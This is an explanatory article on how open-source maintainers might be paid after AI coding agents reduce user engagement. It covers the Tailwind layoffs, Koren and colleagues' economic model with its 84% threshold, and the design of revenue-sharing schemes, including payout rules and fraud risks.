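# Proposed remedies for open-source funding after the 2026 paper "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

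## How open-source maintainers were rewarded, and what AI coding assistants change

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code without paying. Its maintainers fix bugs, review changes that other people propose and publish new releases. Some do this as part of a paid job, and many do it in their spare time. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argued that AI coding assistants cut off much of what maintainers get in return, and called for new ways of paying them. Developers, columnists and funders responded with objections and their own schemes.

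Most open-source code circulates as packages, reusable software that other programs build on. Programmers can download them for free from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) and Maven Central (for Java). The packages a program needs are called its dependencies, and these can have dependencies of their own, forming a chain. For example, a web shop may install a package for payments, which needs a package for handling dates, which needs another package. The shop's developer chose only the payments package and may never learn the names of the others.

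### Earning from code that costs nothing

Maintainers who give their code away can still earn money from it, mostly indirectly. A respected project publicly demonstrates its author's skill, which helps the author get hired. Companies that have trouble with a package pay the person who knows it best for advice. Some maintainers sell a product alongside the free code, such as an enterprise edition or a set of ready-made components, and advertise it in the documentation, where users go to learn how the software works. Others live partly on sponsorship from companies that depend on their code. Salaried staff also produce a good deal of open source. Koren and colleagues cite the 2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey, which put organisations' yearly contribution at $7.7 billion, most of it employees' working time.

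Reputation, consulting and product sales all start with engagement: people read the project's documentation, ask questions in public, report bugs, sometimes contribute fixes, and give the project recognition. For many maintainers, engagement is also a reward in itself. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a conversation at EuroPython 2026, a conference for Python programmers, where fifteen maintainers spent more than two hours discussing how AI tools are changing open source and kept returning to the loss of human connection. The group was too small to represent maintainers in general, but this complaint was not about income.

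Koren and colleagues use the term "vibe coding" for building software through an AI agent that selects and assembles open-source packages, often without the user reading documentation, reporting bugs or otherwise dealing with maintainers. In everyday speech, the phrase tends to suggest an amateur who asks a chatbot for an app and never looks at the code. The economists' definition also includes a professional who checks every line the agent writes but never visits the websites of the packages it chose or contacts their maintainers.

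### The Tailwind case

The problem became famous through Tailwind CSS, a free framework for styling web pages. CSS is the language that sets how a page looks, and Tailwind supplies many short style names that developers attach to parts of a page. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, earned its money by selling a library of finished page components and templates. *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) reports that access cost $299 for an individual and $979 for a team of up to 25. Buyers paid once for everything the company would ever add, so the business was unusually dependent on new customers.

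Tailwind used to find customers through its documentation. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, a developer would search Google for how to do something in Tailwind, land on the documentation, see the commercial products there and perhaps buy one. A coding assistant answers the same question where the developer is already writing code, so the developer never visits the documentation.

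In November 2025 an outside developer proposed adding an "llms.txt" endpoint to the Tailwind site, a text version of the documentation for language models that did not mention the paid products. Adam Wathan, the company's co-founder and chief executive, did not act on the request at first. On 6 January 2026 he laid off three of his four engineers, and the next day, after somebody complained about the delay, he turned the request down and explained why. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, reproduced the reply. Wathan attributed the layoffs to "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". Traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%, while Tailwind itself was bigger and growing faster than ever. Joost, in *The Tailwind paradox*, puts downloads at 75 million a month. Wathan wrote that people found out about the commercial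 products only through the documentation, and that without customers the company could not afford to maintain the framework.

In the Startups for the Rest of Us interview *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, he recalled that revenue peaked at the start of 2023 and then fell by roughly $15,000 a month, gradually enough that each month looked like the lowest it would go. He did not realise until he plotted the trend at the end of 2025 that the company would miss payroll in six or seven months. The layoffs left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee to maintain a framework that AI tools put into new websites by default.

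The fall in traffic cannot by itself account for the fall in revenue. If sales had simply followed visits, a 40% drop in visits would have cut revenue by about 40%. Revenue fell by 80%, so each remaining visit brought in only about a third of what it used to. This fits Wathan's explanation in Tighten's podcast interview *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, where he describes two compounding problems. Fewer people come to the documentation and discover the products, and people who might have bought a page component now have an AI tool make one. He has since named a saturated market and free competitors as further causes, and new sponsors have come to the company's aid. Bringing visitors back to the documentation would help with the first problem but do little about the second. A payment tied to use of the free framework would reach Tailwind Labs whether or not anybody still wanted its components.

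Wathan's refusal also shows how a maintainer's interests can come to conflict with those of his users. He agreed that the text version would be useful to them, but expected it to take away traffic he needed. Gooding contrasts this with Nuxt, another web framework. After the hosting company Vercel bought it, Nuxt made its paid component library free and published documentation for AI tools. Vercel earns its money from hosting, so it does not rely on visits to the documentation to find paying customers.

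### Fewer questions in public

Tailwind is one company with an unusual pricing model, but there is broader evidence that programmers are asking and answering fewer technical questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measured activity on Stack Overflow, the largest website for such questions. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to around 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

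Some of the decline in Stack Overflow posts would have happened anyway, since activity had been shrinking for years, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016. The researchers therefore compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered university and research mathematics, which the free version then handled poorly. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had dropped by 25% relative to these sites. The average drop over the six months was 15%, which fits gradual adoption. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the 25% as a lower bound, because the comparison sites probably lost some posts to ChatGPT as well.

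The votes that posts received from other users hardly changed, and experienced contributors cut back about as much as new ones. These findings also suggest that the decline was not limited to beginners' questions. It has gone much further since. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports 99% fewer new questions in July 2026 than at the 2014 peak, but notes that this count leaves out people who still read the old ones.

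This evidence measures how much programmers ask questions in public, not how much maintainers earn, and Stack Overflow does not pay maintainers. When programmers asked about a package in public, other people could see that it existed and who could answer questions about it, which they can't when the question goes to an AI assistant.

### The economists' argument

Miklós Koren of Central European University in Vienna and his co-authors, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann, built a mathematical model of the open-source economy to study what happens to open source as a whole when this contact disappears. They released the paper in January 2026, and it also appeared as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists.

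Developers in the model make two decisions. They first decide whether to start a project, which takes time and effort, without knowing how good it will be. (Koren and colleagues call the number who start one "entry".) Once they see the result, they decide whether to share it. Sharing also takes work, such as packaging and documenting the code, so developers share a project only if it is good enough to attract users whose attention or money will make up for that work. Users choose among the shared packages and favour the better ones. Developers also build new software out of existing software, so a richer supply of packages makes the next project easier to build.

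Even without AI, developers start fewer open-source projects than would be best for everyone, because they capture only a small part of the value that users get from their code. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" estimates that users receive about a thousand times what developers spend. There was therefore a case for paying maintainers more before coding assistants existed.

AI coding assistants make existing packages easier to use and build on, which lowers the cost of developing new software. Koren and colleagues cite field experiments that found productivity gains of 26% to 56%. But users also turn to the assistant instead of the project, which reduces the engagement that maintainers depend on. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and that depends on who has adopted the tools.

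Suppose first that only developers use AI, while the people who use their packages still read the documentation and ask questions. Projects take less work to start, and the reward per user stays the same. More developers enter, the average quality of shared packages rises and users are better off. But the number of shared packages does not change. Because the extra projects compete for the same users, a project has to be better to be worth sharing, and a larger part of what developers write never gets users. Koren and colleagues connect this with complaints about "AI slop", the large volume of generated code and spurious bug reports that maintainers have had to sort through.

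If maintainers' whole reward depends on direct users, and seven in ten final users also switch to AI agents, the reward falls by 70%. Fewer developers start projects, the variety and average quality of shared packages decline, and users end up worse off despite the better tools. Lower development costs cannot make up for the loss, because new software requires human work as well as existing software. An assistant that makes packages easier to use reduces only part of the cost, while losing the reward removes the reason to start a project. Fewer and poorer packages then make the next project harder to build, which discourages the next developer and reverses the feedback that helped open source grow.

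The paper's title is much blunter than its argument, which is conditional. The decline follows from the assumption that users who come through an agent bring the maintainer nothing and that the maintainer has no other income. Koren told The Register, in remarks reproduced in PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*, that large projects would not disappear overnight and that good ones could still thrive. He worried more about new projects that cannot find their first users, and about maintainers of marginally successful projects who lose heart.

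Direct evidence for the mechanism is limited. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, an article from later in 2026, reports that Koren's group ran experiments with six coding models and found large increases in downloads for the packages the models often recommended, but without the engagement that normally sustains maintainers. If that holds up, the Tailwind pattern extends to many packages, though fewer bug reports do not necessarily mean less income for maintainers.

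### What the economists propose

Koren and colleagues want to change how maintainers get paid rather than slow the adoption of AI, whose benefits they call too large to give up. They suggest three directions. AI platforms could share subscription revenue with maintainers in proportion to how much their agents use each package, an arrangement they compare to Spotify. Foundations, companies and governments could give more in grants and sponsorship. Projects could also seek income that does not depend on direct contact with users, such as enterprise licences, fees for automated access or services for other developers.

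Koren and colleagues do not recommend making everyone pay for open-source software, though some of the press took their proposals that way. Masiero's article for the German technology site heise, *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, has a subheading stating that the study recommends that open-source software "should only be available for a fee". Further down, the article comes closer to their position when it mentions a model that distributes revenue to maintainers and contributors. Under revenue sharing, the AI company would fund the payments from its customers' existing subscriptions, and anyone could still download the package for free. Enterprise licences and access fees would charge some users for some things. If everyone had to pay to use the code, it would no longer be open source.

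## How much a remedy would have to pay

Revenue sharing, grants and enterprise licences would all replace some of the reward that maintainers lose when users switch to AI agents. In the economists' model, a user who comes through an AI agent must bring the maintainer at least 84% of what a direct user brings if developers are to keep starting as many projects as before. This is the figure most often repeated, and InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026) called it "an unrealistic threshold". The same equations give a much lower figure for keeping users as well off as before.

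### What maintainers lose when users switch

Suppose a project has 1,000 users, each worth an average of $1 to the maintainer. Part of that dollar may be reputation or better job prospects, which count the same as money in the model. The average reward per user is π, and its level before AI is π₀. If 700 of the users switch to an AI agent and bring in nothing, the maintainer is left with $300, or an average of 30 cents across all 1,000 users.

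The fall is smaller if some of the reward never depended on how people use the software, as with a grant or an enterprise licence. The model writes α for that share of the original reward. The fall is also smaller if users who come through an agent still bring in something. The "vibe discount", ρ, is the share of the usage-dependent reward that disappears when a user switches, so ρ = 1 means that all of it does. With v for the share of users who go through an agent, the reward per user changes as follows:

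π/π₀ = 1 − (1 − α)ρv

In the example, α is 0, ρ is 1 and v is 0.7, which gives 0.3. The 70% is Koren and colleagues' scenario for widespread adoption, not a measurement.

### How far the reward can fall

Developers in the model keep starting projects until the reward they can expect from one only just covers the cost of building it, Φ. Entry, the number of developers who start a project, is therefore proportional to π/Φ. If the reward and the building cost both fell by 10%, just as many developers would start. AI does lower the building cost, so the reward can fall somewhat without any loss of projects. How far depends on four parameters:

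| Parameter | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How readily users switch between direct and AI-mediated use of the same package | 3 |
| σ | How readily users switch from one package to another | 1.5 |
| β | The share of existing software, as opposed to human work, in making new software | 1/3 |
| γ | How evenly quality is spread across projects; a lower value means more outstanding ones | 3 |

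With γ = 3, one project in eight is at least twice as good as the weakest. A low σ means packages are poor replacements for each other, so users lose more when one disappears. The model assumes θ is larger than σ because two ways of using the same package are more alike than two different packages.

The model's estimate of how useful AI is comes from the share of users who choose it. Users can always go directly to the project, so if 70% prefer an agent, they must benefit from using it. The productivity gain is u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where v is that share. For v = 0.7, u is 1.49, so the average user gets 49% more out of a package of the same quality. Developers building new software get the same gain, but only on the third of their work that existing software accounts for. This lowers their building cost by about 12%, to 1.49^(−1/3) ≈ 0.88 of what it was.

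A lower reward takes back a little of this saving, because developers share fewer packages and the next project has less to build on. Theorem 4 in the paper combines the two effects. Entry stays at its old level or above if

π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the values in the table, ω is 0.1, and 0.3^0.1 is about 0.89. The reward per user can therefore fall by 11%, but it falls by 70% if only direct users bring anything in. In the example, the maintainer needs $887 in total. The 300 direct users bring in $300, so the other 700 have to bring in $587, or about 84 cents each.

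The paper also considers the opposite case, in which AI-mediated users bring maintainers no reward, and again arrives at 84%, this time as the share of the reward that must come from sources that don't depend on usage. Koren and colleagues judge that enterprise and foundation money falls well short of this in many parts of open source.

The 84% figure for α is a share of the reward before users switched. A maintainer whose reward came entirely from direct users would need less than that in grants. The remaining direct users still bring in $300, so $587 of new money, or 59% of the old total, would be enough. Sources can also be combined. If half of a maintainer's reward was already independent of usage, AI-mediated users would have to bring in about 68% of what direct users contribute to the other half.

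The 84% moves when the assumptions do, though not enough to make it a small number:

| Assumption changed | What an AI-mediated user must bring, relative to a direct user |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| θ = 4 instead of 3 | 88% |
| v = 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 77% |
| β = 2/3 instead of 1/3 | 72% |

A higher θ means users switch for a smaller gain, so the same level of adoption implies a less useful tool and a smaller saving for developers. A higher β means AI helps with more of the work of building software. Koren and colleagues treat two thirds as a plausible upper bound for β.

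Each AI-mediated user can bring in less at v = 0.9, which looks odd because wider adoption is the problem the remedy is meant to solve. This happens because, in the model, a 90% share of users implies that the agent is very useful. But there are also more AI-mediated users and fewer direct users. In the example, AI-mediated users would have to bring in $694 altogether instead of $587, so a payment scheme would need more money.

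### Keeping users as well off as before

Entry matters because of what it does for the people who use the software, and users also gain from AI directly. The model measures their welfare as the average quality of shared packages, multiplied by the productivity gain u and by a term that grows with the number of packages to choose from. The paper does not work out how large the reward must be to keep this welfare constant, but its equations (5) and (11) imply an answer. Substituting the first into the second gives

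π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^(σ/θ)

For 70% adoption this is 0.3^0.5, or about 0.55. The maintainer in the example would need $548. Direct users already bring in $300, so the other 700 users would have to bring in $248, or about 35 cents each. The parameters β and γ drop out of the condition. They affect how much users gain or lose, but not whether they gain or lose.

The requirement therefore depends heavily on what a remedy is supposed to preserve. These figures, also calculated from the paper's equations, are for 70% adoption and a maintainer with no usage-independent revenue:

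| What stays at its pre-AI level | Reward per user, compared with before | What an AI-mediated user must bring, relative to a direct user |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shared packages | 100% | 100% |
| Entry | 89% | 84% |
| Users' welfare and average quality | 55% | 35% |

At 84%, users are more than 40% better off than before AI, because they have better tools and nearly as many packages. At 35%, entry and the number of shared packages are both 45% lower, but the better tools make up for the smaller choice. If AI-mediated users bring in nothing, entry falls by 74%, the number of packages by 70% and users' welfare by 36%. Average quality falls by only 5%, so nearly all of the harm in the model comes from having fewer packages.

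According to the paper's conclusion, quality declines as AI use spreads if the vibe discount ρ is greater than σ/θ, which is 0.5 here. To prevent this, AI-mediated users must bring in at least half of what direct users do. That threshold applies at the very start of adoption, when few people have switched and the gains from AI are still small. By the time 70% have switched, the same condition allows ρ to be as high as 0.65, which gives the 35% figure. A contribution of one half would protect users at every level of adoption, while 35% would leave them slightly worse off in the early stages.

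The bar in the policy discussion is even lower. It requires only that ρ be less than 1, meaning that AI-mediated users bring in some revenue. That is enough to keep open source from disappearing as everyone switches to AI-mediated use, but open source could still shrink a great deal.

A funder who cares about users could reasonably aim for about 35%. However, the calculation lets cheaper programming make up for lost packages, so someone who needed one of those packages could still be worse off. It also leaves out the price of the AI tool. If a platform raised its subscription price to pay maintainers, users would lose some of the gain, and keeping them as well off would take more than 35%.

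### What different remedies change

In the model, the number of shared packages is

π/(τΛ^σ)

τ is the cost of sharing a finished project. Λ^σ depends only on γ and σ, and equals 2 with the values used here. The cost of building a project, Φ, does not appear. A grant for starting projects therefore has the same effect as AI tools that only developers use. More projects get started, but the quality needed to share one rises. These two effects cancel exactly because the model assumes that quality follows a Pareto distribution. With a different distribution, such grants might increase or reduce the number of packages.

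Start-up grants still help users, because developers make more attempts and share the best of them. The next table compares a 10% rise in the reward per user with subsidies that cover a tenth of the cost of sharing or building. The percentages are again calculations from the paper's equations, starting from the situation before AI.

| Change | Entry | Shared packages | Average quality | Users' welfare |
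|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per user (π) up 10% | +13% | +10% | +1% | +7% |
| Sharing cost (τ) down 10% | +1% | +11% | −3% | +4% |
| Subsidy for 10% of building cost (Φ) | +13% | 0 | +4% | +4% |

Raising the reward by 10% helps users most but also costs the most. Developers as a group spend about half their reward on building and half on sharing, so subsidising a tenth of either expense costs about half as much and does about half as much good. In the model, the three options therefore offer similar value for money, though they differ in whether users get more packages or better ones.

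Sharing revenue in proportion to measured use would raise π by lowering the vibe discount, and so would charging AI companies for access to a package. Enterprise licences would also raise π, by bringing in revenue that doesn't depend on usage.

The paper lists grants among the usage-independent sources that support π, the reward per user, but elsewhere gives foundation grants as an example of lowering Φ. A grant's effect depends on its conditions. Money that goes mainly to widely used packages raises π. A fixed sum for every released package works like a lower τ, because it covers part of the cost of sharing however many users the package has. An award for starting something new lowers Φ.

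The model has no separate cost for maintaining a package after release. The nearest equivalent is τ, because only developers who share their work have to deal with other people's bug reports and proposed changes. AI has been adding to this work for some projects. InfoQ reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, ended its six-year programme of rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026, after paying out $86,000. By 2025 about a fifth of the reports were AI-generated, and only 5% of all reports were valid. Free security reviews, paid help with incoming reports and better filters would all lower τ without paying the maintainer anything. Steve Ruiz has cut the work on his drawing tool tldraw more cheaply by automatically closing every code change proposed by an outsider, but this also removes some of the engagement that rewards maintainers.

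Readers who check these effects against the paper will find a contradiction about τ. The text claims that a higher sharing cost increases entry, because it raises the quality of what developers share. Equation (9) gives the opposite sign. It puts the percentage change in entry for a 1% rise in τ at

(β/γ − β/σ) / (1 − β/γ)

The model requires γ to be larger than σ, so this is always negative, and with the values used here it is −0.125. Equation (5) is consistent with this. A higher sharing cost raises average quality, but it reduces the number of packages so much that new software costs more to build. The figures above follow the equations rather than the paper's text. The difference matters for policy because, if the text were right, making maintainers' work easier would discourage new projects.

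### Too few projects even before AI

The tests so far use the situation before AI as the target, but developers were starting too few projects even then. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that whenever π is smaller than q̄u, developers start fewer projects than the number that would maximise users' welfare minus the total cost of development. Here q̄u is the user's own benefit, which is the average quality of packages multiplied by how productively people can use them.

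That condition is easy to meet if users receive about a thousand times what developers spend. AI widens the gap by making packages more useful while reducing what their maintainers get back. On this argument, there would be no reason to stop at 84%, and a remedy that raised the reward per user above its old level could be worthwhile.

The theorem gives the direction of the shortfall but not its size, so a funder cannot use it to work out how much more to spend. Koren and colleagues also say it shows there are too few shared packages, but that does not follow from their formula. More entry alone raises the quality of shared packages and leaves their number unchanged. Increasing the number requires a higher reward or a lower sharing cost.

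### How reliable the numbers are

The productivity gain from AI matters most, and the paper took its estimate from field experiments with early coding assistants. Newer tools do far more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. Together they increased commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from 180% to 30% to the later stages, where people still have to review the code and decide what to publish.

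Each of these results could stand in for the model's productivity gain u, and the choice makes a large difference. The calculation again assumes 70% adoption and keeps the other parameters as they were:

| Measure used for the gain | AI-mediated contribution that keeps entry constant | Contribution that keeps users as well off |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, +180% | 62% | None |
| Projects, +50% | 84% | 35% |
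| Releases, +30% | 89% | 54% |

If commits were the right measure, users would be better off even if AI-mediated users brought in no revenue. But that would require θ to be smaller than σ, which the paper rules out by assumption. Releases are a better guide, since users benefit from published software and not from every change made to it before release. Better coding agents therefore do not clearly reduce how much a remedy would have to pay, at least while people remain the bottleneck. The model depends on how much more people get out of an existing package when an agent handles it for them, and none of the three measures quite captures that.

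Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of σ for open-source packages, so they took the value of 1.5 from a 2005 study by Clements and Ohashi of how the variety of video games affected console sales. They expect packages to be harder to replace than games, which would make 1.5 too high. A lower σ would hardly change the 84% but would raise the 35%. If σ were 1.2, AI-mediated users would have to bring in about 45% to keep other things equal for users, because losing variety would hurt more. The number of GitHub stars that open-source projects receive, a rough measure of popularity, suggests that γ is about twice σ.

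The model's results are all ratios, not sums of money, so multiplying 84% by the number of packages doesn't give a budget for AI companies. Calculating a budget would require knowing what direct users were worth to maintainers, including the reputation and job offers that never appeared in any accounts. Money may also be a poor replacement for recognition. A developer who shared code to become known could turn down a payment that would be full compensation in the model.

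The model also leaves out teams, although Koren and colleagues expect larger teams to reduce the harm only marginally. It has no separate enterprise software sector, where companies can charge for access directly and may lose less when customers use agents. The typical user in the model is closer to a programmer building a custom tool for one client or one internal purpose. The 84% may have little relevance to a package whose maintainer draws a salary from a large company.

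Packages in the model differ only in quality. Some real packages are infrastructure that thousands of other programs depend on but few people look at, while others are well-known applications. An infrastructure package may never have earned much from visits to its website, so its maintainer has less to lose from AI. An average payment of 84% could leave many projects far below that level while popular ones receive more than they lost.

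The model compares two settled states. It does not estimate how long the change between them would take, or what would happen meanwhile to existing packages that need maintenance. The 84% is defined by entry, but entry is a poor early warning because AI can fill public repositories with new code while the packages that other software depends on lose their maintainers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) treats the model's decline as a theoretical prediction and recommends tracking whether projects stay in use and get maintained, instead of only counting new ones.

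## Revenue sharing by AI platforms

Under the "Spotify for open source" proposal, an AI platform would record which packages its coding agents load and use that record to divide part of its subscription income among the packages' maintainers. Koren and colleagues point out that agents already identify the packages they import and that platforms already meter tokens, tool calls and downloads. Audited usage data would therefore cost little compared with running the models, and collecting it need not intrude much on users' privacy. In their view, the proposal still lacks agreement among AI companies. In 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*, Koren said that these companies cannot go on free-riding on open source, but that the details remain to be worked out.

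The main attraction of revenue sharing is that money would go to the projects whose software is used. A programmer who once read a project's documentation, and perhaps bought something there, now pays an AI company instead, and the scheme would pass part of that payment to the project's maintainers. They would not need a product to sell or a sponsor who had heard of them.

The pool would also grow as more people switched to AI-mediated use. In the earlier example of a project with 1,000 users, raising adoption from 70% to 90% increases the amount needed to sustain entry by 18%, but the number of AI-mediated users rises by 29%, so a constant payment per subscriber would cover the increase. A foundation with a fixed grant budget would have to ask its donors for more money.

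### Who pays in, and how much

Koren and colleagues do not propose a percentage of revenue for platforms to share. Suppose a platform charges $20 a month and sets aside a tenth of it, or $24 a year per subscriber. Suppose also that a direct user was worth $1 a year to the maintainer of each package. Sustaining entry would take 84% of that, or $0.84 per package, so $24 would cover 28 packages. If the subscriber's software drew on 280, each maintainer would get about a tenth of the required amount. This problem does not arise in their model, where each user picks a single package.

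Many of those 280 would be infrastructure packages with little income to lose, so a scheme meant to replace lost income would pay them little. A scheme meant to reward usefulness might pay them a lot, which would require a larger pool.

"Subscription income" is also becoming harder to define. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used to give subscribers a fixed number of premium requests a month, each of which could use any number of tokens (the small units of text that models process). *GitHub Copilot's Pricing Gamble* describes its move to AI credits, which subscribers spend according to the tokens they use. If a platform shared only its fixed monthly fees, it could shrink the pool by charging more by usage. Sharing a percentage of all income from coding tools would prevent this. The rules would also need to specify who pays when one company sells the coding tool and another supplies the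 model, or the same customer's money could enter the pool twice.

If an AI platform paid a fee each time its agent loaded a package, it would save money whenever the agent wrote the code itself instead. Replacing packages this way is increasingly practical. *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* (Whitacre, 2026) gives the example of Steve Faulkner at the internet company Cloudflare, who rebuilt the web framework Next.js in a week. Charging the platform a fixed share of its income, however many packages its agents load, would remove this incentive to avoid them.

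### Two ways to divide the same money

Suppose two subscribers each put $2 into the pool. During the month, one subscriber's agent loads package P 90 times, and the other's loads package Q 10 times. The platform can divide the $4 in proportion to each package's total loads, which streaming services call "pro rata". Alternatively, it can divide each subscriber's $2 among the packages that subscriber used, which is the "user-centric" rule.

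| Rule | Package P | Package Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | $3.60 | $0.40 |
| User-centric | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Under the pro rata rule, $1.60 of the second subscriber's money goes to a package that subscriber never used. That might be reasonable if 90 loads meant nine times as much benefit as 10, but the count can depend more on how the agent works than on the package's value. An agent may load the same package again each time it tests a program in a fresh environment.

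Counting users instead of loads removes this distortion. P and Q have one user each, so each gets $2 under either rule. The rules still differ when people use different numbers of packages. If the second subscriber also uses a package called R, a pro rata division by users gives each package $1.33, while the user-centric rule gives P $2, and Q and R $1 each. Under the user-centric rule, a package earns more from someone who uses few other packages than from a professional whose projects combine hundreds.

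Metered prices would bring the two rules' results closer together. If subscribers paid into the pool in exact proportion to their loads, the first would contribute $3.60 and the second $0.40, and both rules would give the same result. Metering by tokens would only roughly track loads, however, because an agent can spend many tokens reasoning about a difficult bug without loading anything.

Neither rule distinguishes essential packages from convenient ones. *Software Needs To Be More Expensive* (2024) suggests leaving that judgement to developers by giving each of them $50 to pass on to dependencies of their choice. Developers know which packages would be hard to replace, but they are likely to overlook those they have never heard of, especially when an agent chooses packages for them.

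### What small packages need

Most packages would receive very little under any of these rules. Koren and colleagues count about 125 million code repositories on GitHub, of which only 10.32 million have received a star from another user. Fewer than 400,000 projects are dependencies of another project. With the parameter values used earlier, the top 1% of shared packages in the model collect 10% of the reward, and three quarters earn less than the average. GitHub stars across the whole sample are distributed more unequally than rewards in the model, so actual payments probably would be too.

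Small payments matter because, in the model, the least successful shared package earns just enough to cover the cost of sharing it. If its payment falls, its developer keeps the code private. Extra money for the most popular packages does not lead to more sharing, because their developers would have shared them anyway.

A minimum payout would simplify administration but could discourage developers from sharing packages. In 2024, Spotify stopped paying royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year, and an AI platform might want a similar rule to avoid sending out millions of tiny payments. Suppose maintainers' only reward comes from the revenue-sharing pool, and a package qualifies for payment only if it earns at least twice what it costs to share. The platform divides the money it saves among the packages that qualify. Under the paper's equations, adapted to this case, developers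 would share half as many packages and users would be about 10% worse off.

The minimum payout would raise entry by about 45% in the model. Modelled developers care only about what a new project earns on average, and larger payments to successful packages more than make up for the greater risk of earning nothing. Real developers who need a dependable income, or who would take a small first payment as a sign that the project was worth continuing, could easily decide not to start. 404 Media raises the same concern in its article, asking who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects give up.

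To keep transaction costs down, the platform could hold a package's earnings until they reached, say, $50 and then pay them out. The maintainer of a small package would wait longer but would not lose any money.

### Buying fake use

Sharing revenue according to use gives people a reason to fake that use. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. They alleged that he collected more than $10 million in royalties and spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single one would look suspicious. AI can also produce thousands of software packages, and fake use could be spread over them in the same way.

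The pro rata rule makes this kind of fraud profitable. Suppose 10,000 subscribers each contribute $2 a month to the pool and load packages 100 times. The pool holds $20,000, so each load earns two cents. A fraudster buys one $20 subscription and has the agent load the fraudster's own package 10,000 times. The package collects about $198, nearly all of it from other subscribers. The user-centric rule limits the package to the $2 from the fraudster's own subscription, for a loss of $18. Counting each subscriber only once per package would also prevent the fraud, because repeated loads from one account would earn nothing extra. Metered prices also help if each fake load costs the fraudster more than it earns.

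User-centric payment does not stop people from getting their packages into other people's software. Some programmers already persuade popular projects to add needless dependencies, because high download numbers look good on a CV. A maintainer could also split one package into several. If a subscriber uses ten packages, the user-centric rule pays 20 cents for each. If one maintainer splits a package into five, the subscriber uses 14, and the five parts together collect 71 cents. The extra 51 cents comes from the other nine maintainers. A platform could pay per project instead of per package, but then it would need to identify which packages belong together.

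Fake loads could be worth buying even if they earned nothing directly, because they make a package look popular, which might lead people and AI models to choose it. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* reports that often-recommended packages have a lead in downloads. Payment by use would also pay these packages more, making it harder for newer, possibly better packages to catch up.

### Dependencies, teams and unclaimed money

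In the web shop example from the beginning, the payments package depends on a date-handling package, which depends on a third. Suppose 60 cents of a subscriber's money reaches this chain. The platform could give all of it to the payments package, which the agent chose, or give each package 20 cents. It could also let each package keep half of what it receives and pass the rest down, so the payments package would get 30 cents and the other two 15 cents each.

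All three rules reward some unhelpful behaviour. If only the chosen package counts, a developer can put a thin layer over somebody else's work, rename it and collect the whole payment. If every package counts equally, maintainers can earn more by splitting one package into several. Passing money down the dependency chain encourages maintainers to copy code into their own package instead of depending on the original, which open-source licences generally allow. They then have to apply every later security fix to their own copy.

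The rules also have to allow for teams, whose members must divide the payment. Paying for each recorded code change would be a poor way to do this, since Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increase code changes far more than releases. Letting each project decide avoids this problem, but someone in the project must have the authority to make the decision. Ronacher (2024), in *Accidental Spending*, warns that many projects have no governance for handling money and are not ready to receive it. A payment can start a dispute among volunteers who never had to agree on who was in charge.

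Some maintainers will not want the money, others will never claim it, and a few will be impossible to find. The rules would need to state how long the fund holds their share and where it goes afterwards. They would also need to cover successful forks of abandoned projects, where the original author may have written most of the code but someone else now does all the work.

Many heavily used packages come from companies that don't need the funding. Meta created the web framework React, and Microsoft develops the programming language TypeScript. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, so some of the Copilot revenue it shared could come back to it. Excluding packages that large companies maintain would leave more money for other projects, but many projects depend on both company staff and volunteers.

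An independent fund could make these decisions with fewer conflicts of interest than the platforms, at some cost. *OSS funding (on Redis et al)*, an older forum proposal, suggested that code-hosting sites such as GitHub charge businesses for downloads, keep about 10% and pass on the rest. *Funding open source* proposed that maintainers on GitHub could opt in to receive money for every enterprise user of their package. In return, they would promise to keep their software updated, respond to problems and take part in a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. These conditions would direct money to maintained software instead of abandoned code that remains popular. They would also make a hobby more like a job, which might be too much to ask for a few dollars a month.

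### Collecting through GitHub or a cloud bill

Companies other than AI platforms could also collect the money. A widely discussed post proposed that GitHub charge every organisation an extra $1 per user per month, hold the money in escrow and divide it among packages according to how often each is listed in dependency files. Programmers use these files, such as package.json for JavaScript and requirements.txt for Python, to record the packages their software needs.

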